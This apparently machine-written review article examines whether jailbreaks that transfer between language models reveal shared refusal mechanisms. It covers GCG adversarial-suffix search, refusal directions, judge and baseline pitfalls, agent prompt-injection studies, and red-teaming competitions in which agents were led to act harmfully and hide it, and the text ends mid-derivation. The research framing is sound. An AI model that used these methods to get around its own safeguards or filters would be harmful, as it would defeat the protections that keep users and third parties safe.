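# Transferable jailbreaks as evidence for shared safety mechanisms in language models

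## What jailbreak transfer is and what it could reveal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Attackers usually develop a jailbreak by trying variations on one model, the source model, until something works. Some jailbreaks also work on a target model that wasn't used to develop them, often one from another developer. Researchers call this transfer. Andy Zou and colleagues reported the first large transfer result, for computer-generated strings of text, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

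Transfer matters in practice because an attacker can prepare an attack on a model with public weights and then use it on a commercial one. It is also scientifically puzzling, because companies train their models separately, using data and methods they mostly keep private, yet the same odd input can jailbreak several of them. One possible explanation, the shared-mechanism hypothesis, is that different models refuse requests through corresponding internal mechanisms, which the attack disables in each. If this is right, a fix that works in one model has a good chance of working in others, and findings from small open models should carry over to closed ones.

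### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Preference optimization is a related method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Safety training applies these methods to harmful requests, using refusals as examples and penalising harmful answers in the scoring.

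OpenAI's traditional version of this training taught the model to comply with requests classed as safe and refuse those classed as unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how brittle the result can be. OpenAI's o3 model answered a request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for the safety of the answer. A seriously unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a partial answer or a refusal that offers alternatives can still get a substantial one.

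Developers train models to refuse, but not all use the same methods, so two models that decline the same request may have learned to do so in different ways. Rewarding partial answers also makes the line between refusing and complying less clear.

No set of training examples covers every way to make a request, and jailbreaks exploit the gaps. Some put the request in a role-play, translate it into a language with little training data, or encode it. Others append an adversarial suffix, an often nonsensical string found by automated search.

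### Transfer across models, universality across requests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 defines a universal attack as one that works across a range of malicious requests on a given model. The institute found such an attack for every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for one of those systems, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one for another system, released six months later, took over seven hours and required a new attack.

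That finding concerns universality and doesn't establish whether attacks transfer. Even if every model can be jailbroken, the same attack may not work on all of them. A universal attack may work for many requests on its source model but fail on other models, while another attack may work for only one request but on ten models. The terminology can be confusing because *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses "intra-model transfer" for cases where a suffix for one request works on another request to the same model. Below, transfer always means success on a different model.

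Many developers of commercial models run separate monitoring programs that block harmful exchanges. An attack developed on an open model may stop the commercial model from refusing and still fail because a monitor blocks the output. A failed transfer to such a product is therefore weak evidence that the two models have different refusal mechanisms.

### Activations and the refusal direction

Researchers have to look inside two models to tell whether they share mechanisms. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Each layer adds a contribution to the list and passes the sum on. The list often has several thousand entries, so one can picture an activation as a point or an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

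Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Write $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}(p)$ for the activation at layer $l$ for prompt $p$, at a fixed token position near the end of the prompt. With $n$ harmful prompts $h_i$ and $m$ harmless prompts $b_j$, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

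$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}^{(l)}(h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}^{(l)}(b_j)$$

They used 128 prompts of each kind, computed the difference at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

A toy example with two-number activations shows how the vector is used. If the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the refusal direction is (4, 0), because the groups differ only in the first number. A new request with activation (4, 7) has a dot product of 16 with that direction. If a suffix moves the activation to (2, 7), the dot product falls by 8, to 8. Ball and colleagues call this drop the suffix push.

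The subtraction produces a vector for any two sets of prompts, and that vector reflects every average difference between them, including topic and tone. Only experiments on behaviour justify calling it a refusal direction. In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The vector is also specific to one layer of one model. Another model's activations may contain more or fewer numbers, and even when the count is the same, there is no reason to expect the fifth number in one model to correspond to the fifth in the other.

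### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The raw figure misleads when a model answers some of the requests anyway. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put the same 50 harmful requests to several open models with and without attacks. With suffixes from an automated search, Vicuna, a chat model that researchers consider easy to jailbreak, gave harmful answers to 34% of them, and Meta's Llama 2 to 18%. Without any attack the rates were 24% and 0%. The suffixes thus gained 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 18 on Llama 2, the reverse of the order that the raw rates suggest. (On 50 requests these gains amount to five and nine extra successes, so the order is not secure either.)

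A high compliance rate without an attack can also mean that the requests were not very harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, on which models complied 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

The comparison must also allow the same number of tries with and without the jailbreak. If a single response is harmful with probability $p$, and tries are independent, at least one of $K$ responses is harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ = 1% and 90 tries, this probability is about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request from Llama 2 and counted a request as a success if any response was judged harmful. Their success rate was 83%, close to the 88% an earlier comparison reported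 for its best jailbreak, though with a different judge. A team that tries twenty candidate attacks on a target model and reports whether any worked should therefore also try the unmodified request twenty times.

Then there is the judge. Early studies matched phrases: a response counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". Later ones trained classifiers to recognise harmful content or a particular harmful behaviour. A third kind is the graded judge, a language model that scores a response against written criteria. The best-known example comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*:

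$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that neither refuses nor helps scores 0.

The choice of scoring method can decide whether an attack appears to succeed. For attacks that translate requests into rare languages, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a classifier and 2.7% by a graded judge. When they read 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. For an attack based on nested fiction, however, the classifier gave a lower success rate than the graded judge, 0% against 37.3%. Newer judges generally match human ratings more closely. Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that phrase matching overstated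 success by 0.48 on average and their own judge by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six classifiers and language-model judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the first set, even the most accurate counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes.

Such errors can make an attack appear to transfer when it doesn't. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes and $f$ the share of failures that it mislabels as successes, the expected measured rate is $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. If a target refuses every request even under attack, the expected measured rate is still $f$. Subtracting the rate measured without the attack removes this baseline and leaves $(t-f)$ times the true gain, but only if $t$ and $f$ are the same with and without the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out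 that nonsensical suffixes may produce rambling answers that judges misclassify more often, and that a judge's errors can differ from one target model to the next.

No single judge is enough to test the shared-mechanism hypothesis. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so an attack may switch off refusal in the target but leave it too impaired to give a useful answer. A graded judge scores that as failure, which is appropriate for estimating danger but can hide the attack's effect on the refusal machinery. Phrase matching detects the missing refusal but also counts gibberish as success. Arditi and colleagues reported separate scores for refusal and harmfulness, which works better for this question.

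### Three meanings of "shared mechanism"

Two models share a mechanism in a weak sense if they refuse the same requests and are vulnerable to the same attacks. Transfer tests sample this behaviour directly, but they do not show how either model produces it.

A stronger claim is that the models have the same features, that is, the same internally represented properties of the input, up to a linear change of coordinates. In that case one matrix $M$ and one offset $\mathbf{c}$ convert the activations of model A into those of model B for every prompt $p$:

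$$\mathbf{a}_B(p) \approx M\,\mathbf{a}_A(p) + \mathbf{c}$$

If we average both sides over harmful prompts and again over harmless ones, subtracting one average from the other cancels the offset and gives $\mathbf{r}_B \approx M\,\mathbf{r}_A$. So $M$ should map model A's refusal direction approximately onto model B's. A fair test has to use prompts that weren't used to fit $M$, because a matrix with millions of adjustable entries can match a small set of prompts perfectly even when the models have nothing in common.

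In the strongest sense of a shared mechanism, both models contain the same circuit, so corresponding components, connected in corresponding ways, carry out the same steps. The main components of a transformer, the design behind current language models, are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's activation separately. Two models could both represent harmfulness but use different circuits to turn that representation into a refusal.

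In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) show that models can behave similarly while relying on different circuits. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and by preference optimization. In every base model the three methods produced different refusal directions, with the reasoning version furthest from the other two. They then swapped activations in and out to find which components mattered. In Llama 3.1, the largest effect came from an attention head after plain imitation and from a late MLP block after reasoning training, while preference optimization spread the effect over many MLP blocks. The plain and reasoning versions of Llama failed almost equally often on one set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, at 47.8% and 45.3%, but the rates on a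 second set were 34.3% and 6.7%, so their behaviour was only partly similar. Preference optimization also used a smaller set of training prompts than the other two methods, which makes its differences harder to attribute to the method alone.

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute, have argued over the same distinction under the name "universality". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines universality as multiple models developing the same features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues tested this on small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. All the networks used the same general algorithm, but they implemented it with different representations depending on their random starting point. This supports a weak form of universality and counts against the strong form. One group had concluded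 that networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learn entirely separate circuits, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that the supposedly different networks have representations of equivalent shape. These results suggest that whether two circuits count as the same depends on the level of description, so researchers need to specify that level before they can test the shared-mechanism hypothesis.

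### Four explanations of transfer

The hypothesis is that jailbreaks transfer because models share a mechanism for refusing. If so, a transferable attack should lower the activation along the refusal direction in both the source and target models, and the size of the drop should predict whether the attack works. Restoring that activation in the target should make the attack fail. Fewer attacks should transfer between two models that learned to refuse by different methods, even if the models are otherwise alike.

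The common element may instead be the general way models represent their inputs. Networks that differ in size, design and even training task often come to represent inputs in similar ways, and the similarity grows with size and performance, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) argues that jailbreaks exploit flaws in these general representations, on which safety training merely builds. If so, jailbreaks should transfer better between models with more similar activations, even when similarity is measured only on harmless prompts. Transfer should also increase if someone makes the models more alike without changing how they refuse, and inputs that make a model fail on harmless tasks should transfer as well.

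A third possibility is shared training data. Developers train on much the same web text and some of the same public collections of refusals, and some use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Ball and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different image classifiers tend to learn similar fragile patterns, which leaves them open to the same attacks. If data is the cause, models with a common data source should share weaknesses even when their designs differ, and models of the same design trained on separate data should share few.

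The last explanation attributes transfer to the form of the prompts. A model may have learned to refuse requests that look like the short, blunt examples in its safety training, and an attack may work simply because it differs from them in length, format, language or tone. The two pyrotechnics requests to o3 are consistent with this explanation. Several models could learn the same shallow cue but process it through unrelated mechanisms. If so, a prompt's form should predict its success on most models, regardless of their activations. Rewording an attack to remove its unusual form while keeping its meaning should make it fail on every model.

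These accounts are compatible because they describe different steps in one causal chain. Common data can give models similar representations, refusal training can attach similar mechanisms to those representations, and a surface cue can determine whether those mechanisms activate. If jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with shared ancestry, the refusal explanation could still be right, and the ancestry may explain why the models' refusal mechanisms are similar.

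We would expect some transfer under all four explanations, so we can't use transfer alone to choose between them. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. As an example with invented figures, suppose an attack's success on a second model is mainly due to one of these four causes or a fifth. The fifth is that the models have nothing relevant in common and the attack works by luck. Each cause starts with a probability of 20%. The table gives the chance of each of two observations under each cause, and the updated probabilities.

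| Main cause | At the start | Chance of transfer | After seeing transfer | Chance that restoring the refusal direction stops the attack | After seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal machinery | 20% | 80% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| General representations | 20% | 80% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
| Training data | 20% | 80% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
| Surface features | 20% | 80% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
| Nothing in common | 20% | 10% | 3% | 30% | 2% |

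The fourth column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of transfer (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first four rows and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the last), then divided by the total, 0.66. Transfer lowers the probability of luck from 20% to 3%. It raises the refusal explanation from 20% to 24%, but it raises the other three by the same amount, so the odds among the four don't change. The second observation does favor the refusal explanation, because the table gives it a 90% chance under that explanation and a 30% chance under any other. The 30% is open to dispute. If flawed representations or surface cues also work through the refusal direction, the chance in those rows is closer to 90%, and the second observation does little more than the first to separate them from the refusal explanation.

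## Tests of computer-generated suffixes on models they were not made for

A computer finds an adversarial suffix by making small changes to a string and measuring the effect on one particular model. The result is mostly gibberish, with an occasional readable fragment. If it also jailbreaks another company's model, the two models must share a weakness that no person would have guessed. It is not very surprising when handwritten jailbreaks transfer, because people tend to pick tricks that they expect to work on any chatbot. Suffixes do transfer, and Ball and colleagues call this "empirically well-established", but published success rates range from almost 100% to zero. The differences between the tests matter as much for the shared-mechanism hypothesis as the successes do.

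### How a suffix search works

Most of these tests use a method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It starts from a harmful request followed by a row of placeholder tokens. The search doesn't aim at any particular harmful text. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer with a phrase of agreement, because a model that has started to agree usually carries on. Write $x_i$ for a request, $y_i$ for the agreeing opening to that request, and $s$ for the suffix. The search tries to minimise

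$$L(s) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{i}\log p_m(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that source model $m$ gives to the opening. $L$ is small when every source model is likely to agree to every request.

Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust them gradually. Instead, it uses the gradient to estimate how $L$ would change if a different token stood at each position. It then lists promising replacements, measures the real effect of a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process for hundreds of steps. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so the source models are always open ones.

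Summing over many requests pushes the search towards a universal suffix, and summing over several source models is meant to make transfer more likely. The formula does not include the target model, so any transfer to it is a by-product of fitting the source models.

### The 2023 results on commercial models

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They used 25 harmful requests to find the suffixes and 388 others to test them. The table shows the percentage of the 388 requests on which each commercial model complied.

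| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to open with agreement | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
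| "Ensemble" | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the 388 requests when no attack was present and 34.5% with the better Vicuna suffix, an increase of 26.5 percentage points, or about 103 requests. The second row gives a stricter comparison. When GPT-4 was asked in plain English to open with agreement, it complied with 13.1%, and compliance was 21.4 points higher with the suffix.

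The last row needs the most care. It counts a request as a success if any of four strings worked: the three short suffixes or the long joined one. The first row allows a single try. Repeating the bare request four times would have changed little on the GPT and Claude models, because the team had switched off random sampling for them, so a fairer baseline would have been four random strings of the same length. With PaLM 2 they left sampling on and counted a success if any of several completions complied, so its 66.0% is a best-of-several on top of a best-of-four. (The paper's overview puts GPT-3.5 at 87.9% and GPT-4 at 53.6%, which is higher than anything in its own results table.)

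The team also scored answers by matching refusal phrases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compared that method with a stricter GPT-4o judge on open models and found that phrase matching substantially overstated the success of these same attacks, so the 2023 gains are probably too high. But phrase matching would have to be very inaccurate to produce the whole jump from 1.8% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5, so some transfer surely took place.

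The table fits better with several weaknesses, each common to some of the models, than with one mechanism that all five share. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, while the rate on GPT-4 fell slightly. Claude 2 resisted the suffixes. If a suffix worked by disabling a component common to all these models, the choice of source models should matter much less, and its effect should be similar across targets. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

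Some of the suffixes failed for reasons other than refusal. GPT-4 did worse with the joined suffix than with the short ones because the long string often confused it, and it asked the user what they meant. Some of the successes are just as uninformative. The suffixes worked nearly every time on several open models not used in the search, but on one of these, Pythia, the plain instruction to agree also worked nearly every time, so there was hardly any refusal to overcome.

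### Thirteen open models, and mostly no transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reran the search and tested the resulting suffixes, which they call "triggers", on 13 open models. They first titled the paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and later gave it a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Six of the 13 models had learned safety through preference training, by reinforcement learning or preference optimization. These were two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2, and two versions of a model called Starling.

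They used the groups of source models that had done well in 2023: the smaller Vicuna alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each group they made three suffixes and reported the average gain over the rate without a suffix, counting any negative gain as zero. They judged responses with Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content. They replaced the original collection of requests, 25 of which contained the word "bomb", with a more varied subset. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to find them, which if anything should have helped the attack.

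Suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and the suffixes from Vicuna alone had some effect on the smaller Guanaco. Transfer to the preference-trained models was very poor. In the paper's first version, the mean gain was zero for the larger Gemma, the smaller Llama 2 and the later Starling. Gains could not be negative, so none of the nine suffixes produced any gain on those models.

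To test whether suffixes made on Vicuna were unsuited to models with stronger safety training, Meade and colleagues made suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, singly and in pairs. These didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa.

This last result is the most useful in the study because it shows how little can be inferred from a failed transfer. The two Llama 2 models come from the same developer and family, and few pairs are more likely to refuse in the same way. If suffixes don't transfer even between them, a failure between less related models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

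The likely reason is that the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were made for. Three suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 raised the success rate on that model by an average of 4 percentage points, or three extra successes in 75 attempts. Of the three made on both Llama 2 models together, two drew no harmful answers from either model.

Models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on a public set of ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 4% of the unmodified requests in one benchmark, but suffixes from other models transferred to it readily, as they did to some models trained to imitate a stronger chatbot. Meta's own chat version, built on the same base, showed almost no transfer. Both versions began with the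 same general representations, so those representations can't be sufficient for transfer, and the difference must come from post-training. This weakly favors the refusal explanation over the one based on general representations. The evidence is weak because stronger safety training may protect a model without changing which mechanism it uses to refuse.

### Why both results can be true

Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer to some models. Meade and colleagues found that a typical suffix doesn't transfer to most models. They say that suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models may exist, but that this search doesn't find them reliably.

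Part of the gap comes from how suffixes were selected. The 2023 table reports the better of two suffixes in one row and, in another, counts a success if any of four strings worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes. If success varies a lot between suffixes, the best of a few can have a high success rate even when the average is close to zero.

Luck could explain some of the zeros as well. Suppose that one suffix in ten transferred to the smaller Llama 2. Nine independent suffixes would then all fail $0.9^9$ = 39% of the time, so the first experiment could easily have missed the transfer. But Meade and colleagues later tested suffixes from 21 source groups, three from each. Apart from the suffixes made on the smaller Llama 2 itself, even the best group had almost no effect on that model. If one in ten transferred, the other 60 suffixes would all fail less than 1% of the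 time, so the model was resistant, at least to this kind of search.

The two teams also used different judges, and phrase matching tends to give higher success rates than a classifier. Meade and colleagues capped replies at 64 tokens, so they may have missed answers that became harmful after that point. The targets differed too, with five commercial products in one study and 13 open models in the other. The results partly agreed where they overlapped. Using phrase matching, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

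### Tests on newer models

Much of the later research still reports its highest success on GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search to make a suffix on Vicuna and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a program to generate suffixes, had near-total success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results show that suffixes do transfer, but to an old model that was already the easiest GPT target in 2023. Results on stronger models conflict. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports strong transfer from Vicuna to closed models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for every earlier attack it tested on GPT-5.

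*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test on open models. The team took 100 suffix attacks from each of 20 source models and tried all 2,000 on five targets. On Mistral 7B with no added defence, 36% succeeded. Mistral is also easy to attack directly. When Mistral and Llama 3 8B were both given an existing defence, RMU, suffixes made on the model itself still succeeded 73% of the time on Mistral, against 4% on Llama 3. Suffixes from other models succeeded 33.9% of the time on Mistral and 1.0% on Llama 3. As with Llama 2, the target's own resistance seems to limit how well suffixes transfer to it.

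The transfer rate also depends on the requests. When Wertheizer and colleagues switched to a different benchmark and five source models, the rate on Mistral fell to 11.8%, and the rate over all five targets was 5.3%. The two tests give very different estimates of how common transfer is.

The clearest comparison within and across model families comes from tests on AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material and takes actions such as sending email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. The search placed optimised tokens before and after the planted instruction. The source model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They made some attacks for a single task and others to work across many tasks,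 then tried them unchanged on seven other models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Attack made for one task | Attack made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

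The attacks succeed much less often on models outside the Qwen family. Size alone can't explain the drop, because the attacks still worked about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters as the source model. Models in a family usually share data, design and post-training, so the result is compatible with any of the explanations that rely on similarity between models. But it counts against a strong version of the shared-mechanism hypothesis, in which models from all the main developers have the same weakness.

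A program checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so no judge has to interpret the wording of an answer, which is an advantage over the chatbot tests. But an attack also counts as failed if the agent begins to go along with it and stops halfway. GPT-5 often asked clarifying questions where another model would have acted, and this alone defeated many of the attacks.

The rates also include any successes the attacker's instruction would have had without the optimised tokens. On the source model, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in tasks set in a workplace chat program and 20% in banking tasks, though almost never in the other two settings. Some of the success on the larger Qwen models may therefore have come from the instruction itself.

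Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking in the mistake the model makes. An agent should send a harmless email when its user asks, but not when the instruction comes from a stranger's text. A model could use separate mechanisms to refuse harmful requests and to ignore planted instructions, in which case the family boundary in this experiment would tell us little about refusal. GPT-5 also held up well against attacks made with direct access to it. The best automated method in the study, which writes its injections in ordinary language, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The low success rate of transferred attacks on GPT-5 may therefore reflect general robustness more than any difference from Qwen.

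### Overfitting to the source model

A search can reduce $L$ by exploiting something that many models have in common or a quirk of the source model, but only the first kind of progress transfers to other models. The longer the search runs, the more it may rely on quirks, which is known as overfitting. Consistent with this, Zou and colleagues found that in some cases suffixes from a long search of around 500 steps transferred less well than suffixes from earlier in the same search, even though the later suffixes fitted the source models better.

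In the agent study, attacks made for many tasks kept 76% of their source-model success rate when transferred to Qwen3-32B (36.0 versus 47.5), while those made for one task kept only 40%. An attack that has to work on many tasks can rely less on the details of any one task, and perhaps also less on the details of the source model.

But part of this drop may be a statistical artefact. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only with attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B. Across all tasks, the single-task attacks had succeeded on that model 23.0% of the time, while the selected ones had succeeded 61.3% of the time. Some of the selected attacks had probably succeeded by luck, and their success rate would have fallen on a second test of the same model. Selection raised the success rate of the many-task attacks less, from 24.1% to 47.5%, so luck would have inflated it less.

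Wertheizer and colleagues looked for overfitting to individual requests and found little. Suffixes made for one request to Mistral worked 51.3% of the time when attached to unrelated requests to the same model, and how far the search had progressed made little difference. A suffix can therefore be close to universal across requests and still be specific to its source model. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes lost most of their effect even on a fine-tuned copy of the source model, but the fine-tuning seems to have been a defence, so added robustness could explain the loss.

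Overfitting makes failed transfers weaker evidence against a shared refusal mechanism. Even if two models refuse through corresponding mechanisms, a search on the first might find a suffix that depends on how that model splits up or represents a few unusual tokens, and the suffix would then fail on the second. To count a failure as evidence against a shared mechanism, one would first have to show that the suffix works on its source model by acting on the refusal mechanism, which can't be determined from success rates.

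### Hidden filters and patches

Closed models are also harder to test because hidden instructions or a separate monitor can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone. Zou and colleagues suspected that monitoring had lowered their success rate on Claude. Its chat interface seemed to check requests with a content filter before the model answered, while the API did not.

Even a good filter can completely change how a result looks. If an attack would jailbreak the model itself on a share $a$ of requests, and a filter stops a share $b$ of those successes, the tester measures

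$$(1-b)\,a$$

If, for example, $a$ = 30% and $b$ = 95%, the measured rate is 1.5%. That is as low as the rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the agent study, even though the attack in this example works on the model about as often as the Qwen attacks worked within their own family. Gibberish is also unusually easy for programs to spot, so filters are likely to hide the transfer of suffixes more than the transfer of attacks in normal prose. People outside the company usually cannot measure $b$.

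Patches also make transfer results harder to interpret over time. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing them, which gave the companies time to respond. A company might train its next model on examples of such suffixes, or block them outside the model. Either change would reduce transfer even if the model had originally used the same refusal mechanism as the source models. When Meade and colleagues later found little transfer to GPT-4, the cause might have been a patch, a weaker set of suffixes, or a real difference between GPT-4 and the source models. Meade and colleagues left the commercial models out of their main analysis for this reason.

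Successes on closed models are easier to interpret than failures, because an attack has to get past both the model and any safeguards around it. The gains on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 are therefore good evidence that those models shared some weakness with Vicuna. For failures, open models provide far better evidence, since researchers can run the weights themselves without external safeguards. The zero success rate on the smaller Llama 2 is therefore due to the model itself, while outsiders can't tell whether the zeros on GPT-5 are due to the model or the safeguards around it.

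## Tests of attacks written in ordinary language across models

People write most attacks in ordinary language by hand, changing the wording after each reply, and some have done it for prize money. The organisers of two large competitions later tried the successful attacks on other models. Many worked there too, and these attacks transferred far better than most suffixes. But most of them tested whether an agent obeys the wrong instructions, rather than whether a model refuses a harmful request.

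### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs AI security contests, held the first competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents powered by 22 models, and over 60,000 succeeded. In each of 44 scenarios, the goal was to make an agent break its own rules, for instance by getting a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Participants could talk to the agent or plant instructions in material it would read. They didn't know which model they were attacking.

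The team then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models also worked best on other models. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to fail on the same attacks. o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source, while other models resisted far more of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition. The team took the high transfer rates as a sign of "underlying shared vulnerabilities". In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's results, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks work on other models.

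In the second competition, participants could only use planted text, a method called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their external filters, so results on closed models are better evidence about the models themselves than in most tests of suffixes.

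The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries, depending on the target. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but transferred to no closed model. These make up about a third of the 276 Qwen attacks in the replay, so many attacks don't transfer even to the weaker commercial models. However, the team picked these 95 because they had failed to transfer, and it tried each attack only once per model. A single try is unreliable, since many attacks failed when the team reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. A rerun success rate of 50% was among the better results,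 so a transfer rate of 44% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

### Why attacks transfer from robust models to weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also raises the possibility that several models share weaknesses. The asymmetry alone doesn't support the idea of shared weaknesses, because it would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

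Suppose participants try the same pool of attacks on a robust model $R$ and a weak model $W$. Write $P(R)$ and $P(W)$ for the shares of attacks that work on each, and $P(R,W)$ for the share that work on both. The transfer rates in the two directions are

$$T_{R\to W}=\frac{P(R,W)}{P(R)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{W\to R}=\frac{P(R,W)}{P(W)}$$

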